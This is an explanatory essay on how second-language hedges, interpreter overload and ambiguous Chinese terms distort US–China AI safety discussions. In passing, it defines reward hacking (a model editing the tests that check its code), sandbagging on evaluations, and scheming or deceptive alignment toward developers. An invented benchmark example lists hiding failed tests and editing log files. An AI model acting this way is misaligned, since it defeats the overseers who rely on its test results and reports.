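Even a listener who keeps the hedge may misjudge its strength. The American might privately put the chance of sandbagging at 5%, but "can't rule out" could also mean 40%. Climate scientists have studied this problem because the IPCC describes risks with words such as "unlikely". For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and they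 did better when a numerical range appeared next to the words. "Can't rule out" may be especially easy to misjudge because it is worded negatively. Michael Smithson, who worked on the study, said in ANU's *Does language impact climate scepticism?* that negative wording made the error worse.

The pattern was much the same in every language, so people misread hedges even in their first language. The IPCC's readers were also laypeople who had the sentence in print. AI researchers know more about uncertainty, but at a meeting they hear the phrase only once.

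A second-language speaker can also hedge too much or too little. The usual Chinese word for "maybe", 可能, can mean anything from "might" to "probably", depending on the context. If the researcher's laboratory has strong evidence that formatting caused the drop but she says "maybe it's the format", the Americans will think she is guessing. If she leaves out the "maybe" because she is in a hurry, they will think she knows what happened to a model she has never tested.

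### Judging risk in a foreign language

Working in a second language might improve some decisions. Psychologists call this the foreign-language effect. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (2026) describes the founding experiment, in which Keysar and colleagues asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and choose between two programmes. One would certainly save 200. The other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also comes to 200 on average.

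Most people prefer a programme with a certain outcome to a risky one when they read about lives saved. That preference shrinks or disappears when they read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that the certain one means 400 people will die. The wording affected people's choices less in a foreign language. By analogy, a Chinese participant working in English might react more evenly than an American to "the monitor caught 90% of the attacks" and "the monitor missed 10% of the attacks".

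*A Blind Spot in Research on Foreign Language Effects* (2018) cites another study that found the same reduction. But the effect doesn't extend to every kind of bias. In *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, Vives, Aparici and Costa (2018) ran six studies on outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, and the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it fits a stereotype. Using a foreign language changed neither, even when the researchers brought emotion into the scenarios.

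Researchers also disagree on the cause. The original explanation was that a foreign language feels less emotional, but *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* (2023) reports that lower arousal mostly did not predict the change in people's decisions. *Effects of collaboration on the foreign language side effect* (2026) mentions another proposal, that a foreign language adds mental load at first but weakens the intuitions that interfere with careful reasoning.

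There is less evidence on negotiation. *The foreign language effects on strategic behavior games* (2022) examines the effect in games where one player's result depends on what another does. These games are closer to bargaining than the disease problem is, but players don't have to defend a test result in a fast discussion with colleagues, so an organiser would be unwise to count on English improving anyone's judgement.

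### What second-language speakers gain

If two Chinese researchers are unsure whether an American said "can" or "can't", they can ask each other in Chinese without leaving the table. They can also agree on an answer in Chinese. Most of the Americans can't confer privately at the table, because everybody in the room understands English.

People in the carmakers' teams switched to their first language all the time. According to Tenzer, Pudelko and Harzing, they did so because it was faster, because they were overloaded, or because they were upset and wanted to say exactly what they meant. Once they had switched, they tended to stay in that language. Where German speakers were in the majority, their side conversations could take up a substantial part of a meeting. Some colleagues didn't mind, provided the conversation was short and somebody summarised it afterwards.

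Switching to Chinese doesn't keep a discussion private, since some American China specialists will understand every word. It can also annoy the people it leaves out. For *Walking Through Jelly* (2009), Beyene, Hinds and Cramton interviewed and observed 145 members of nine project teams at one organisation. Non-native speakers were anxious about speaking English, native speakers felt excluded and devalued, and the way each group coped made things worse for the other.

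Hinds, Neeley and Cramton (2014), in *Language as a lightning rod*, studied 96 members of six software teams and found that hostile subgroups formed around language differences only where people were also fighting over power. In a dialogue between Chinese and American experts, the power struggle is between their governments, and the participants may get on well. They also meet for only a few days at a time and can confer in their own language over coffee, away from the other side. But if the Chinese participants talk quietly among themselves for a minute after an American proposal, the Americans could easily suspect plotting when relations are bad.

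Second-language speakers can also claim afterwards that they misunderstood. A German employee at one carmaker said that everyone had nodded at a meeting, but three months later it turned out that no one had understood, "or wanted to understand". Colleagues called this hiding behind the language barrier. Tenzer, Pudelko and Harzing couldn't tell how often the accusation was fair. Participants in unofficial talks have less reason to feign misunderstanding, because nothing they agree to binds them. They can still be suspected of it, and a researcher who missed the word "not" has no good way to prove it.

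## How human interpreters work and where they lose information

With an interpreter, the Chinese researcher could raise her objection in Chinese without worrying about "can" and "can't". But the interpreter still has to hear the difference, and in simultaneous interpreting has to do so while talking. Nobody appears to have published error counts from interpreted AI safety talks. The closest evidence comes from the UN and the European Parliament, and the rest comes from experiments with professional interpreters and students.

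### Four tasks at once

A simultaneous interpreter says one phrase while she listens to the next and remembers whatever came in between. The best-known account of how people manage this is the effort model, which Daniel Gile, an interpreter and researcher, developed in the early 1980s to explain why good interpreters make mistakes in easy passages. Gile (1999), in *Testing the Effort Models' tightrope hypothesis in simultaneous interpreting*, divides the work into listening (which includes understanding), short-term memory and production. Coordination, or dividing attention among the other three, takes effort too. The interpreter copes as long as

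listening + memory + production + coordination < her total capacity.

Gile assumes that doing all three tasks at once takes at least as much capacity as doing any two, though he doesn't mean a strict sum, because the tasks may share some mental resources. The interpreter can also fail with capacity to spare if she puts too much of it into one task. She might search for an elegant Chinese phrase and miss the speaker's next few words.

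According to Gile's "tightrope hypothesis", interpreters work close to their limit most of the time, so a small extra demand can cause an error, sometimes several seconds later. Suppose an American says, "The Frontier Model Evaluation Working Group met in May and didn't agree on a threshold." The interpreter has to work out how the five words of the name fit together and say them in Chinese. She gets the name right, but while saying it she misses the easier word "didn't", so her listeners hear that the group agreed on a threshold.

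Gile tested the hypothesis on ten professionals, nine of whom had at least 15 years' experience. They interpreted a 100-second answer by George Fisher, then the new head of Kodak, from English into French. Gile counted only flagrant errors and omissions, which other interpreters confirmed, and found them at 17 points in the answer. At eight of those points, only one or two of the ten made a mistake or left something out, so the words themselves can't have been very hard.

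The interpreters then interpreted the same answer a second time. Most improved, but six of the nine with a usable second recording made new mistakes in places they had got right the first time. Fisher had talked about distributing images "in perhaps ways that are totally different". On the second attempt, one interpreter left out "perhaps" and another replaced it with "certainly". Both had kept the hedge the first time, so they knew how to translate it.

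The model is hard to test more directly, because nobody can say how much capacity a phrase uses or how much an interpreter has left. Van Paridon, Roelofs and Meyer (2019) complained that they couldn't see how to test it at all. *Testing the efforts model of simultaneous interpreting* gives it some support. The study recorded the brain responses of Russian–English interpreters, who seemed to pay less attention to incoming speech when they had more to remember. Gile himself later described the model as a set of teaching tools in *The Effort Models of Interpreting as a Didactic Construct* (2021). An organiser can use it to identify which kinds of sentence are risky, but not to predict how many errors to expect.

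### Waiting, guessing and word order

An interpreter has to choose how far to stay behind the speaker. The longer she waits, the more of the sentence she understands before translating it, but the more she has to remember. At 140 words a minute, a four-second lag means remembering about nine words.

Interpreters working between English and Chinese often have to wait because the two languages order words differently. The English phrase "the model that refused to answer questions about pathogens" becomes 拒绝回答病原体问题的模型 in Chinese, literally "refuse-answer-pathogen-questions model", with the description first. An interpreter working into Chinese hears "the model" at the start but needs it at the end. She can avoid the wait by starting with "this model refused to answer", but then her listeners may not realise that the speaker was picking out one model among several.

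An interpreter working from Chinese into English may have to wait for the verb. A speaker might say 我们对模型在部署期间的联网权限进行了评估 ("We assessed the model's internet access during deployment"). The word for "assessment", 评估, comes last. Ending with 限制 instead would change "assessed" to "restricted". English needs the verb straight after "we", so the interpreter has to wait or guess. If she guesses "restricted" and the speaker says "assessed", her listeners hear about a safeguard that doesn't exist, unless she corrects herself.

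A safer solution is to keep the Chinese order: "On the model's internet access during deployment, we did an assessment." This is clumsy English, but the interpreter doesn't have to guess or wait long. Gile describes a 1996 thesis in which Andrew Dawrant suggested that interpreters handle Chinese sentences of this type both by guessing and by keeping the original order, to spare their memory. Japanese usually puts its verbs last, and *Word Order in English-Japanese Simultaneous Interpretation* (2024) found that interpreters between English and Japanese similarly kept the English order by repeating some phrases and delaying others.

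### Numbers and lists

Interpreters have trouble with numbers because context helps so little. An interpreter who misses the last word of "the model lied to its testers" can make a reasonable guess, but cannot tell from the rest of the sentence whether a score was 61.4 or 64.1. Interpreters working into Chinese must also convert large numbers, because Chinese counts in ten-thousands. For example, 250,000 becomes 二十五万, "twenty-five ten-thousands", and a slip can easily make the figure wrong by a factor of ten.

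*Simultaneous interpretation of numbers and the impact of technological support* (Desmet, Vandierendonck and Defrancq, 2018) collects error rates from earlier studies. In one experiment, professional interpreters got wrong or omitted nearly 30% of numbers when the speaker was slow and 43% when the speaker was fast. In another, 28 professionals had an error rate of about 40%. The rate was about 18% in recordings from the European Parliament. Interpreters there work with a partner who can write the numbers down for them, which may explain the difference, although Desmet and colleagues couldn't verify this.

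They also ran their own experiment, in which ten students interpreted speeches from French or German into Dutch. Without help, the students got 73% of years right, 70% of simple whole numbers and 51% of decimals, but only 32% of complex whole numbers such as 65,400. Omissions made up 106 of the 174 errors. When somebody put each number on a screen as soon as the speaker had said it, overall accuracy rose from 56.5% to 86.5%. Professionals would probably have done better than the students without the screen and gained less from it. It still makes sense for speakers in an AI dialogue to put their figures on a slide.

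An interpreter who gets a number wrong can also get the words around it wrong. *Inaccuracies and strategies related to cognitive overload in simultaneous interpreting* (2026) examined one professional interpreting unscripted answers to questions between English and Mandarin at real conferences. The combination of numbers, reordered sentences and too long a lag behind the speaker caused errors in both the numbers and the words around them.

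Lists are hard for similar reasons, since each item is new information and the next follows immediately. There are fewer measurements of how often interpreters lose list items, but they can lose detail even in a list of two. When Fisher said "scientists and engineers", one of Gile's ten interpreters said "researchers" and another said "the scientific world".

### Fast speakers and written scripts

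The UN recommends that speakers keep to about 120 words a minute. Zhao and Pöchhacker (2025), in *Quality in simultaneous interpreting with text*, studied technical speeches that professionals interpreted from English into Chinese at a UN committee on outer space. This is probably as close as published research comes to an interpreted AI meeting. Most delegates kept roughly to the recommended speed, but the Swedish and Canadian delegates read their statements at about 150 words a minute.

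Fast speech leaves interpreters less time for every task in the effort model, and it also seems to be stressful. Korpal (2016), in *Interpreting as a stressful activity*, measured higher heart rates in ten trainees when they interpreted speech at about 144 words a minute than at 107, though their blood pressure didn't differ significantly. But speed is seldom the only problem. *Propositional information loss in English-to-Chinese simultaneous conference interpreting*, which drew on recordings of 17 interpreters, also traced losses to accents, dense information and technical content.

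A script helps with some of this. Zhao and Pöchhacker compared the same interpreter's work on the Canadian's speech, with the text in the booth, and on the Swede's, without it. With the script, the interpreter was more accurate on names, numbers and terms but less fluent and at greater risk of losing something critical. With only two speeches, by different people, the comparison can't show how much of this the script caused. But the danger is plausible, because reading is an extra task and interpreters tend to follow the text even when the speaker departs from it. If a scientist hands over her text in advance and then adds "except in the last test" as she speaks, her Chinese colleagues may never hear the exception.

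### Leaving things out on purpose

Interpreters also omit words deliberately. "What I'd basically like to say at this point is that the test failed" can become "The test failed" without harm. This compression gives an interpreter time to catch up. Korpal describes a long-running disagreement over omissions, which some researchers treat as mistakes or emergency measures and others as sensible decisions.

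A transcript doesn't always show whether an interpreter summarised deliberately or lost content because their memory was overloaded. *NAIST-SIC-Aligned* (2023), a collection of TED talks interpreted from English into Japanese, separates the two. *Word Order in English-Japanese Simultaneous Interpretation* uses length instead. It treats omissions as possibly reasonable if the interpreted sentence is 60–90% as long as a written translation, and assumes that meaning was probably lost if it is shorter. This test is rough, because an interpreter can halve a wordy sentence without losing any meaning, and leaving out the word "not" barely changes the length.

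Better interpreters seem to be better at choosing what to leave out. In the English–Chinese comparison from *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), the weakest eight human performers on each text made about twice as many minor omissions as the best eight, but nearly four times as many major ones. Even a good interpreter can misjudge a phrase like "as far as we know", which is padding in small talk but may be the most important part of a sentence about a safety test.

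### Thirty seconds of a test report

Suppose an American researcher says the following at 140 words a minute, which takes 30 seconds:

"The new model scored 61.4 percent on our sabotage benchmark, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 54.9 to 67.9. The old model's score is inside that range, so this may not be a real increase. If it is, it comes from three tasks: hiding failed tests, editing log files and slowing down other people's code. We're going to repeat the run next month."

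The benchmark is a standard set of tests, and the confidence interval is the range of scores that fit the result after allowing for chance. The example is invented, and the risks in the table are inferences from the studies above.

| Seconds | Content | Risk | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Score of 61.4 percent | Medium | "About 60 percent" |
| 5–11 | Confidence interval | Very high | One end of the range is wrong, or the whole range is missing |
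| 11–18 | May not be a real increase | High | The doubt disappears |
| 18–27 | Three tasks | High | Only two tasks remain |
| 27–30 | Repeat run next month | Low | "Next month" is missing |

In the first sentence, Chinese would normally name the benchmark before the score, so the interpreter has to remember 61.4 until she hears which test it belongs to. Chinese also puts "percent" before the number, as in 百分之六十一点四, so she can't begin saying the figure until she has heard "percent" in English. Meanwhile, the speaker has moved on to the interval, which contains three more numbers.

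With a four-second lag, the interpreter is saying the interval, 54.9 to 67.9, from about the 9th second to the 15th. Meanwhile, the American is explaining that the old model's score is inside that range. These plain words would normally be easy, but the interpreter may be too busy with the numbers to take them in. If she misses them, she hears "a real increase" and has to guess what came before it.

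If the interpreter sees the problem coming, she can shorten the passage: "The new model got about 61 percent on our sabotage test, give or take six or seven points. The old model is within that, so there may be no real change. Any gain is in hiding failed tests, editing logs and slowing other people's code." This leaves out the decimals, the 95 percent and the repeat run, but a Chinese researcher would still draw the right conclusion.

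If she doesn't, she may say, "The new model scored 61.4 percent on our sabotage benchmark, a real increase. It comes from hiding failed tests and editing log files." This sounds more exact because it keeps the decimal, and a listener who knows no English has no reason to doubt it.

### Fatigue, distance and relay

Simultaneous interpreters can't keep going for long, so they work in pairs and usually switch every 15 to 30 minutes. The International Association of Conference Interpreters advises against turns of more than 30 minutes, according to *Simultaneous Interpreting in Prolonged Turns*. The resting interpreter can still help by writing down numbers and looking up terms.

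The evidence for limiting turns to exactly 30 minutes is thin. Korpal points out that an influential 1998 study of long turns had only five participants. The kind of error it found matters more for AI talks than the exact limit. Tired interpreters made more errors of meaning, while their grammar, style and intonation barely suffered, as Moser-Mercer (2005) explains in *Remote interpreting*. Someone listening in Chinese might not notice these errors, because the speech would sound as smooth as before. The interpreter may not notice either. NAJIT's *When Perception is not a Reality*, written for court interpreters, warns that she may carry on for another half hour before she realises.

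Interpreters' accuracy may decline sooner when they work remotely. Moser-Mercer followed six interpreters at a three-day meeting in Geneva in 1999. They alternated between working in the conference building and working from a booth elsewhere, where they watched the meeting on a screen. All but one did worse in the remote booth, where errors began to increase after 15 to 18 minutes, compared with about 30 minutes in the building.

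Video links have improved since then, and later results are mixed. *The impact of remote interpreting settings on interpreter experience and performance* (Chmiel, Spinolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2010 comparison in which outside judges found remote and on-site work about equally good, although the interpreters were less satisfied with their remote work. Chmiel and colleagues also tested 36 professional interpreters, all working remotely. Accuracy was lowest when partners could communicate only by text chat, and about the same whether they sat next to each other or could see and hear each other online. Organisers who have to use remote interpreters should therefore at least let partners talk to each other.

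Relay interpreting, in which one interpreter works from another's version, can lose information at two steps instead of one. If each interpreter renders 82% of numbers correctly, as in the European Parliament, and their errors are independent, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of about 67% correct after both steps. *Disfluency in relay and non-relay simultaneous interpreting* found that relay versions at the UN General Assembly were shorter than direct ones, but a shorter version may be more concise without losing anything important. Pöchhacker, in *Relay interpreting*, calls the existing research on relay "regrettably modest".

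### Notes and questions in consecutive interpreting

According to Moser-Mercer, many leading consecutive interpreters refused to use simultaneous interpreting when it was introduced in the 1930s and 1940s because they thought it much less precise. A consecutive interpreter hears the whole passage before she starts, so she doesn't have to guess a Chinese verb before hearing it or hold a number in memory while she waits for the name of a test. She also speaks at her own pace, without having to listen at the same time.

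Remembering everything until then is difficult. Interpreters take notes, mostly in symbols, abbreviations and figures, because they can't write down every word at speaking speed. For the test report, an interpreter might write "new 61.4", "54.9–67.9", "old in", "↑?" and a word for each of the three tasks. She needs the numbers on paper because she can't reconstruct them from the argument. If she forgets the question mark after the arrow, she may later present the increase as certain.

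Taking notes also takes attention, because the interpreter has to decide what to write and then write it while the speaker continues. In a 1991 experiment, Gile found that students who took notes got more names wrong than students who didn't. The students were beginners, and practice should reduce this effect.

Interpreters performed better in simultaneous than in consecutive mode in two studies, contrary to the view that consecutive interpreting is more precise. In Gile's *Consecutive vs. Simultaneous*, ten interpreters rendered an English speech into French simultaneously and ten did so consecutively. The simultaneous versions were clearly more accurate overall and kept more of the digressions and minor modifiers, though the consecutive interpreters handled the speaker's unfinished sentences better. Chmiel and colleagues cite the other study, which examined remote police interviews. Neither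 study establishes which mode is more precise in a technical discussion, where speakers can stop after every two sentences and put their figures on the screen.

A consecutive interpreter can also ask questions before she begins interpreting, an advantage that such comparisons may miss. She can ask, "Was the lower end 54.9 or 55.9?", or ask the American to repeat the list or explain what "editing log files" involves. An interpreter in a booth can't easily stop the meeting, so she has to leave a gap, guess, or tell her listeners that she missed something. It is not known how often a consecutive interpreter's questions prevent errors in AI talks. She will ask only if she notices a problem, so she would have no reason to ask if she misheard "can't rule out" as "can rule out".

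## Machine learning vocabulary in the interpreter's booth

An interpreter can hear a technical term clearly but mistake it for an ordinary word, so she has no reason to ask about it. She may also know a Chinese equivalent that half the listeners use for something else. Machine learning has many such terms, partly because researchers like to give old words new meanings.

No recordings or transcripts of interpreted AI safety talks appear to be public, but Chinese research surveys, standards and official translations show which words an interpreter has to choose between. Claims about the effects of a wrong choice are mostly inference.

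### Ordinary words with technical meanings

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. The Chinese word is 权重, used in *国际人工智能安全报告* (2025), the Chinese summary of an international scientific report on AI risks chaired by Yoshua Bengio. An interpreter new to the subject might say 重量, which means physical weight. The mistake is almost harmless because no listener will think the speaker means how heavy the model is. "Attention", the mechanism a model uses to work out which parts of a text matter most to each other, is 注意力, and a mistake there also tends to produce obvious nonsense.

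"Policy" is more dangerous because both of its meanings can fit the same sentence. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, a policy is the rule by which it picks its next action. Chinese researchers call that 策略, while a government or company policy is 政策. If an American tells a table of engineers and former diplomats that "we changed the policy after the incident", that could mean the laboratory retrained its model or rewrote its staff rules. In everyday Chinese, 策略 also means a strategy. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese-language survey from Peking University, uses it both for the policy that training improves and for the tricks a system might use to deceive the people grading it.

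Alignment, or making an AI system's aims match people's, is 对齐 in Chinese, literally "line up evenly". Staff at Chinese technology companies also say 对齐一下 when they want two teams to agree on something, so 我们还需要对齐 could mean "we still have to align the model" or "we still have to sort this out between us".

Chinese researchers noticed the problem early. In *Large Language Model Alignment*, another Chinese survey, Xiong (2023) complained that the field had not agreed on its key terms. Authors switched between 对齐, AI对齐 and 价值对齐 ("value alignment"). Some wrote 人机对齐 ("human–machine alignment"), which does not specify whether the machine should adapt to people or people to the machine. In machine translation, 对齐 instead means matching words or sentences in two languages.

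### New terms without a settled translation

A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score without doing its task, for example by editing the tests that check its code instead of fixing the code. Xiong translates the term as 奖励劫持 ("reward hijacking") or 奖励游戏 ("reward gaming"). Ji and colleagues use 奖励破解, in which the verb 破解 can also mean cracking a password.

Any of these terms works in print with the English in brackets. In the booth, an interpreter who meets 奖励劫持 for the first time will probably say "reward hijacking", and an American may picture an outsider seizing control of the training. The Chinese summary uses 劫持 for that kind of attack, in a warning that someone could hijack an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to reach a goal.

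Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't check themselves. Ji and colleagues call it 可扩展监督, and Xiong calls it 可扩展的监管. But 监管 is also the ordinary word for regulation. The Shenzhen Foreign Affairs Office's *公共服务领域英文译写规范：人工智能* (2026), a city standard for English on signs and in the names of AI facilities, lists 人工智能监管 as "AI Regulation". An interpreter could therefore say "scalable regulation" without hesitating, and policy experts would think the speaker had proposed a law.

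An interpreter can paraphrase "sandbagging" in Chinese using wording from Ji and colleagues. They describe evolving computer programs that learned to tell evaluation from training and 故意降低 ("deliberately lowered") the rate at which they copied themselves during evaluation.

"Scheming" is harder to translate. It means pretending to share the developers' goals in order to pursue different ones later. A literal translation, 密谋, tends to suggest people plotting together. The closest term in the two surveys is 欺骗性对齐 ("deceptive alignment"). Xiong uses it for a model that behaves well in training so that nobody will modify it, then follows its own goal once it is in use. Ji and colleagues apply it more broadly to systems that deliberately mislead their supervisors. An interpreter could use it for "scheming" in most sentences, but not when the speaker contrasts scheming with deceptive alignment.

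Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for instance with better instructions or tools. If a laboratory says its elicitation was weak, the model may be more capable than its score indicates. One possible translation, 诱导, suggests leading somebody on, and Ji and colleagues use it for red-teaming, in which testers provoke a system into misbehaving. "Our elicitation was weak" could then sound like "we didn't try very hard to trick it", so 激发 ("bring out") is a safer translation.

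### Near-synonyms that have to stay apart

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Explainability usually means giving a reason for a particular answer after the fact. Xiong uses 可解释性 for interpretability and 可说明性 for explainability, and treats explainability as one part of interpretability. The Shenzhen standard gives "Explainability" as the English for 可解释性 but "Interpretable Model" for 可解释性模型.

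Suppose a Chinese researcher says her team used 可解释性 methods to find that a model recognises when it is being tested. If the interpreter says "explainability methods", the Americans may think the team asked the model for its reasons, which would be much weaker evidence than something the team found inside the model.

An evaluation is a judgement about a system, a test is one way of reaching that judgement, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tests that lets people compare systems. The Chinese terms are 评估, 测试 and 基准测试 respectively, so an interpreter can keep them apart if she has time. If she uses 测试 for all three, "we've run the benchmark but haven't finished the evaluation" becomes "we've run the test but haven't finished the test".

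评估 also means "assessment", and researchers often say 评测, which combines evaluating and testing. The Chinese summary uses all of these words, and one sentence contains 评测估, which isn't a word. An editor presumably replaced one term with another and left a character behind.

Verification and validation are even harder to separate, because 验证 can mean either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) puts validation under defining a system's purpose, and verification under checking that the system works as specified. An engineer who says 还没有验证 ("we haven't done the 验证 yet") could mean that the team hasn't checked the model against its specification, or that it hasn't checked whether the specification is right.

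In Chinese, a single syllable can separate the term for general-purpose AI, which includes today's chatbots, from the term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at nearly everything. The Chinese summary calls general-purpose AI 通用型人工智能. Without the 型, it becomes 通用人工智能, the standard term for AGI. Even with time to revise, which interpreters don't have, the translators dropped the 型 at least twice, and as a result one sentence literally describes the current benefits of AGI.

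Other pairs sound identical. Power-seeking, the tendency of a system to gather resources and influence, is 权力寻求, but 权力 ("power") has the same pronunciation and tones as 权利 ("rights"). Ji and colleagues write 权利寻求 ("rights-seeking") in their introduction and the correct 权力寻求 later. An interpreter would normally guess "power" from the context, but philosophers do discuss whether AI systems could have rights, so the interpreter can't rule out "rights-seeking".

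The meanings of two more Chinese words depend on the words next to them. In the Chinese summary, 推理 means "reasoning" in 科学推理 ("scientific reasoning") but "inference" in 推理扩展 ("inference scaling", or letting a trained model use more computation on a problem). Some Chinese authors call an agent 代理, which can also mean a proxy, so 代理目标 could mean either the agent's goal or a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. Much alignment research is about the gap between these two goals.

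### Acronyms and English words in Chinese speech

An interpreter can repeat "RLHF" letter by letter and keep up with the speaker. Researchers will recognise it as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, but a retired general probably won't. Some acronyms can mislead researchers too. Xiong uses ARC for the Alignment Research Center, which tested whether the model GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, while the Chinese summary mentions ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. "The ARC results" could refer to either, and an interpreter who expands the acronym may pick the wrong one. Ji and colleagues group their four goals for alignment under the name RICE, which an unprepared interpreter may translate as the food.

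Chinese researchers also use many English words when they speak Chinese. One is "token", the unit in which a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. Ji and colleagues left it in English. According to Liu (2026), in *“词元”成为Token的中文翻译*, Chinese already had 代币 for a token in cryptocurrency and 令牌 for one that grants access to a computer system when the head of the National Data Administration used 词元 for the language model sense at a forum in March 2026. The next month, Xinhua (2026) reported that China had published 22 draft standards for data vocabulary, which set Chinese and English names for "token" and other terms.

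People don't all switch to a new term at once. *中国词元经济优秀实践案例* (August 2026), a Peking University questionnaire, asks companies about their 词元 volume in one question and their "Token" output speed in another. An interpreter working into Chinese can now say 词元, but her listeners may be more used to "token". If she has prepared from older material and says 代币, an engineer may briefly think she means cryptocurrency.

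When a Chinese speaker uses the English word, the interpreter into English already has the term she needs, provided she recognises it in a Chinese accent. She can't always just repeat it, though, because Chinese may use the word differently. For example, Xinhua's *小词元如何撬动AI大产业* quotes the expression AI一下, which uses "AI" as a verb and means roughly "ask an AI about it".

### 安全 can mean safety or security

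In discussions of AI, "safety" usually concerns harm from how a system behaves, and "security" concerns protection against people who attack, steal or misuse it, though English speakers don't always keep to this distinction. Chinese uses 安全 (ānquán) for both, as in 食品安全 (food safety) and 国家安全 (national security). An interpreter translating 人工智能安全 into English therefore has to choose between "AI safety" and "AI security", even though the speaker hasn't made that choice and may never have needed to.

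Translators who could spend days on a title have translated 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security", in different ways. The Shenzhen standard alone uses several translations. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the word twice in the title of one draft standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and chose a different English word each time. Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, used both words in the title *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*.

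| Chinese | Published English |
|---|---|
| 人工智能安全 | AI Safety (Shenzhen) |
| 模型安全 | Model Security (Shenzhen) |
| 注意安全 | Caution (Shenzhen, on warning signs) |
| 网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求 | Cybersecurity Technology – Basic Safety Requirements for Generative AI Services (CSET) |
| 人工智能安全治理研究报告 | AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (ChinAI) |

DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security" even in a passage about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which are mostly about robots not hurting people. The newsletter AI Safety in China calls the country's first national standards in this area "AI security" standards, and they probably include the one whose draft CSET called a "safety" standard. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from a European standards office in China, describes an "AI Safety" framework issued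 by a committee "on Cybersecurity". In Chinese, the names of the framework and the committee share a word, so nobody would find the combination odd.

The Chinese word ānquán can mean "safety" or "security", and an interpreter who chooses the wrong one can cause a misunderstanding that neither speaker notices. Suppose a Chinese researcher says 这个模型的安全还有问题 ("there are still problems with this model's ānquán"), meaning that the model will explain how to make a toxin. The interpreter says "security", so the American asks who has access to the servers. The researcher replies that access is very restricted, and both are satisfied, though they haven't discussed the toxin problem.

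Context often shows whether 安全 means "safety" or "security". Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, on the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, after talks with Brookings in Munich that February. The introduction uses 国际安全 (international security) and 安全风险, which could mean "safety risks" or "security risks". Because the paper is about terrorists and criminals, an interpreter can be fairly confident in choosing "security risks".

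Context helps less when a speaker compares several kinds of 安全. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026) argues that 人工智能安全 involves more varied risks and less mature defences than traditional 网络安全 (cybersecurity) and 数据安全 (data security). If the interpreter translates 人工智能安全 as "AI safety", the Americans hear a contrast between safety and security. If she says "AI security", they hear about a third branch of security and may think only of hackers.

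The distinction between safety and security can disappear when English is interpreted into Chinese. Translated word for word, "this is a safety problem, not a security problem" becomes 这是安全问题，不是安全问题 ("this is an ānquán problem, not an ānquán problem"). The Chinese summary avoids this by translating "safety and security" as 安全和安保, but 安保 makes many people think of guards and bag searches. The Tsinghua centre's *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024) uses 安全、可靠和值得信赖 AI, which corresponds to the common English phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" but literally means "safe, reliable and trustworthy". In the booth, a paraphrase is better, such as 是模型自己会出问题，不是有人攻击它 ("the model itself may go wrong; it isn't that someone is attacking it").

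Names cause the same trouble. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and many people took that as a change of priorities. The Chinese summary, from just before the change, uses 英国人工智能安全研究所, which fits both names because 安全 means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese listener told about the renaming could therefore hear the same name twice.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the Chinese name of the China AI Safety and Development Association as 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". An interpreter who translates the name literally will use an English name that American listeners may not recognize.

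Even when an interpreter chooses the right English word, the two sides may mean different things by it. CSET notes that the draft standard it translated is mainly meant to stop AI systems from producing content that the Communist Party objects to, including criticism of its monopoly on power. An American who hears "safety requirements" may think of bioweapons or loss of control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about assuming that Chinese and Western experts worry about the same risks, and gives as an example a pledge on 人工智能安全 that Chinese technology companies signed in December 2024. Matt Sheehan, whom it cites, interprets the term's vagueness differently, arguing that it has begun to include international concerns about existential risk. An interpreter who says "AI safety" every time may hide this disagreement from her listeners.

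### What each option costs

When a difficult term comes up, the interpreter can keep the English word, translate it literally, paraphrase it, or ask for clarification. The table uses "reward hacking" as its example, with an assumed speaking rate of about 270 Chinese syllables a minute.

| Option | What she says | Time | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the English | "Reward hacking" | 1 second | Non-specialists don't understand |
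| Translate literally | 奖励破解 ("reward cracking") | 1 second | Sounds like the work of a hacker |
| Paraphrase | 模型钻评分规则的空子，没有真正完成任务 ("the model exploits loopholes in the scoring rules without really doing the task") | 4 seconds | She misses what comes next |
| Ask | "Do you mean that the model cheated?" | 10 seconds or more | Interrupts the speaker; difficult from a booth |

The paraphrase takes about three seconds longer than the short versions, and in that time a speaker at 140 words a minute says seven more words. If the term comes up ten times, the delay adds up to half a minute. A sensible compromise is to paraphrase once, add the English term, and use only the English term after that. This works well for "reward hacking", but it doesn't help with 安全, because the interpreter doesn't know which English word the speaker would want.

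The word 安全 can mean either safety or security. An interpreter can translate it as "safety and security", which is quick and usually not wrong. But this makes a speaker who had one problem in mind seem to have two, and whoever drafts the joint statement may give each its own paragraph. "Safety, or possibly security" is clumsier but more honest, because it shows that the interpreter is unsure which one the speaker meant.

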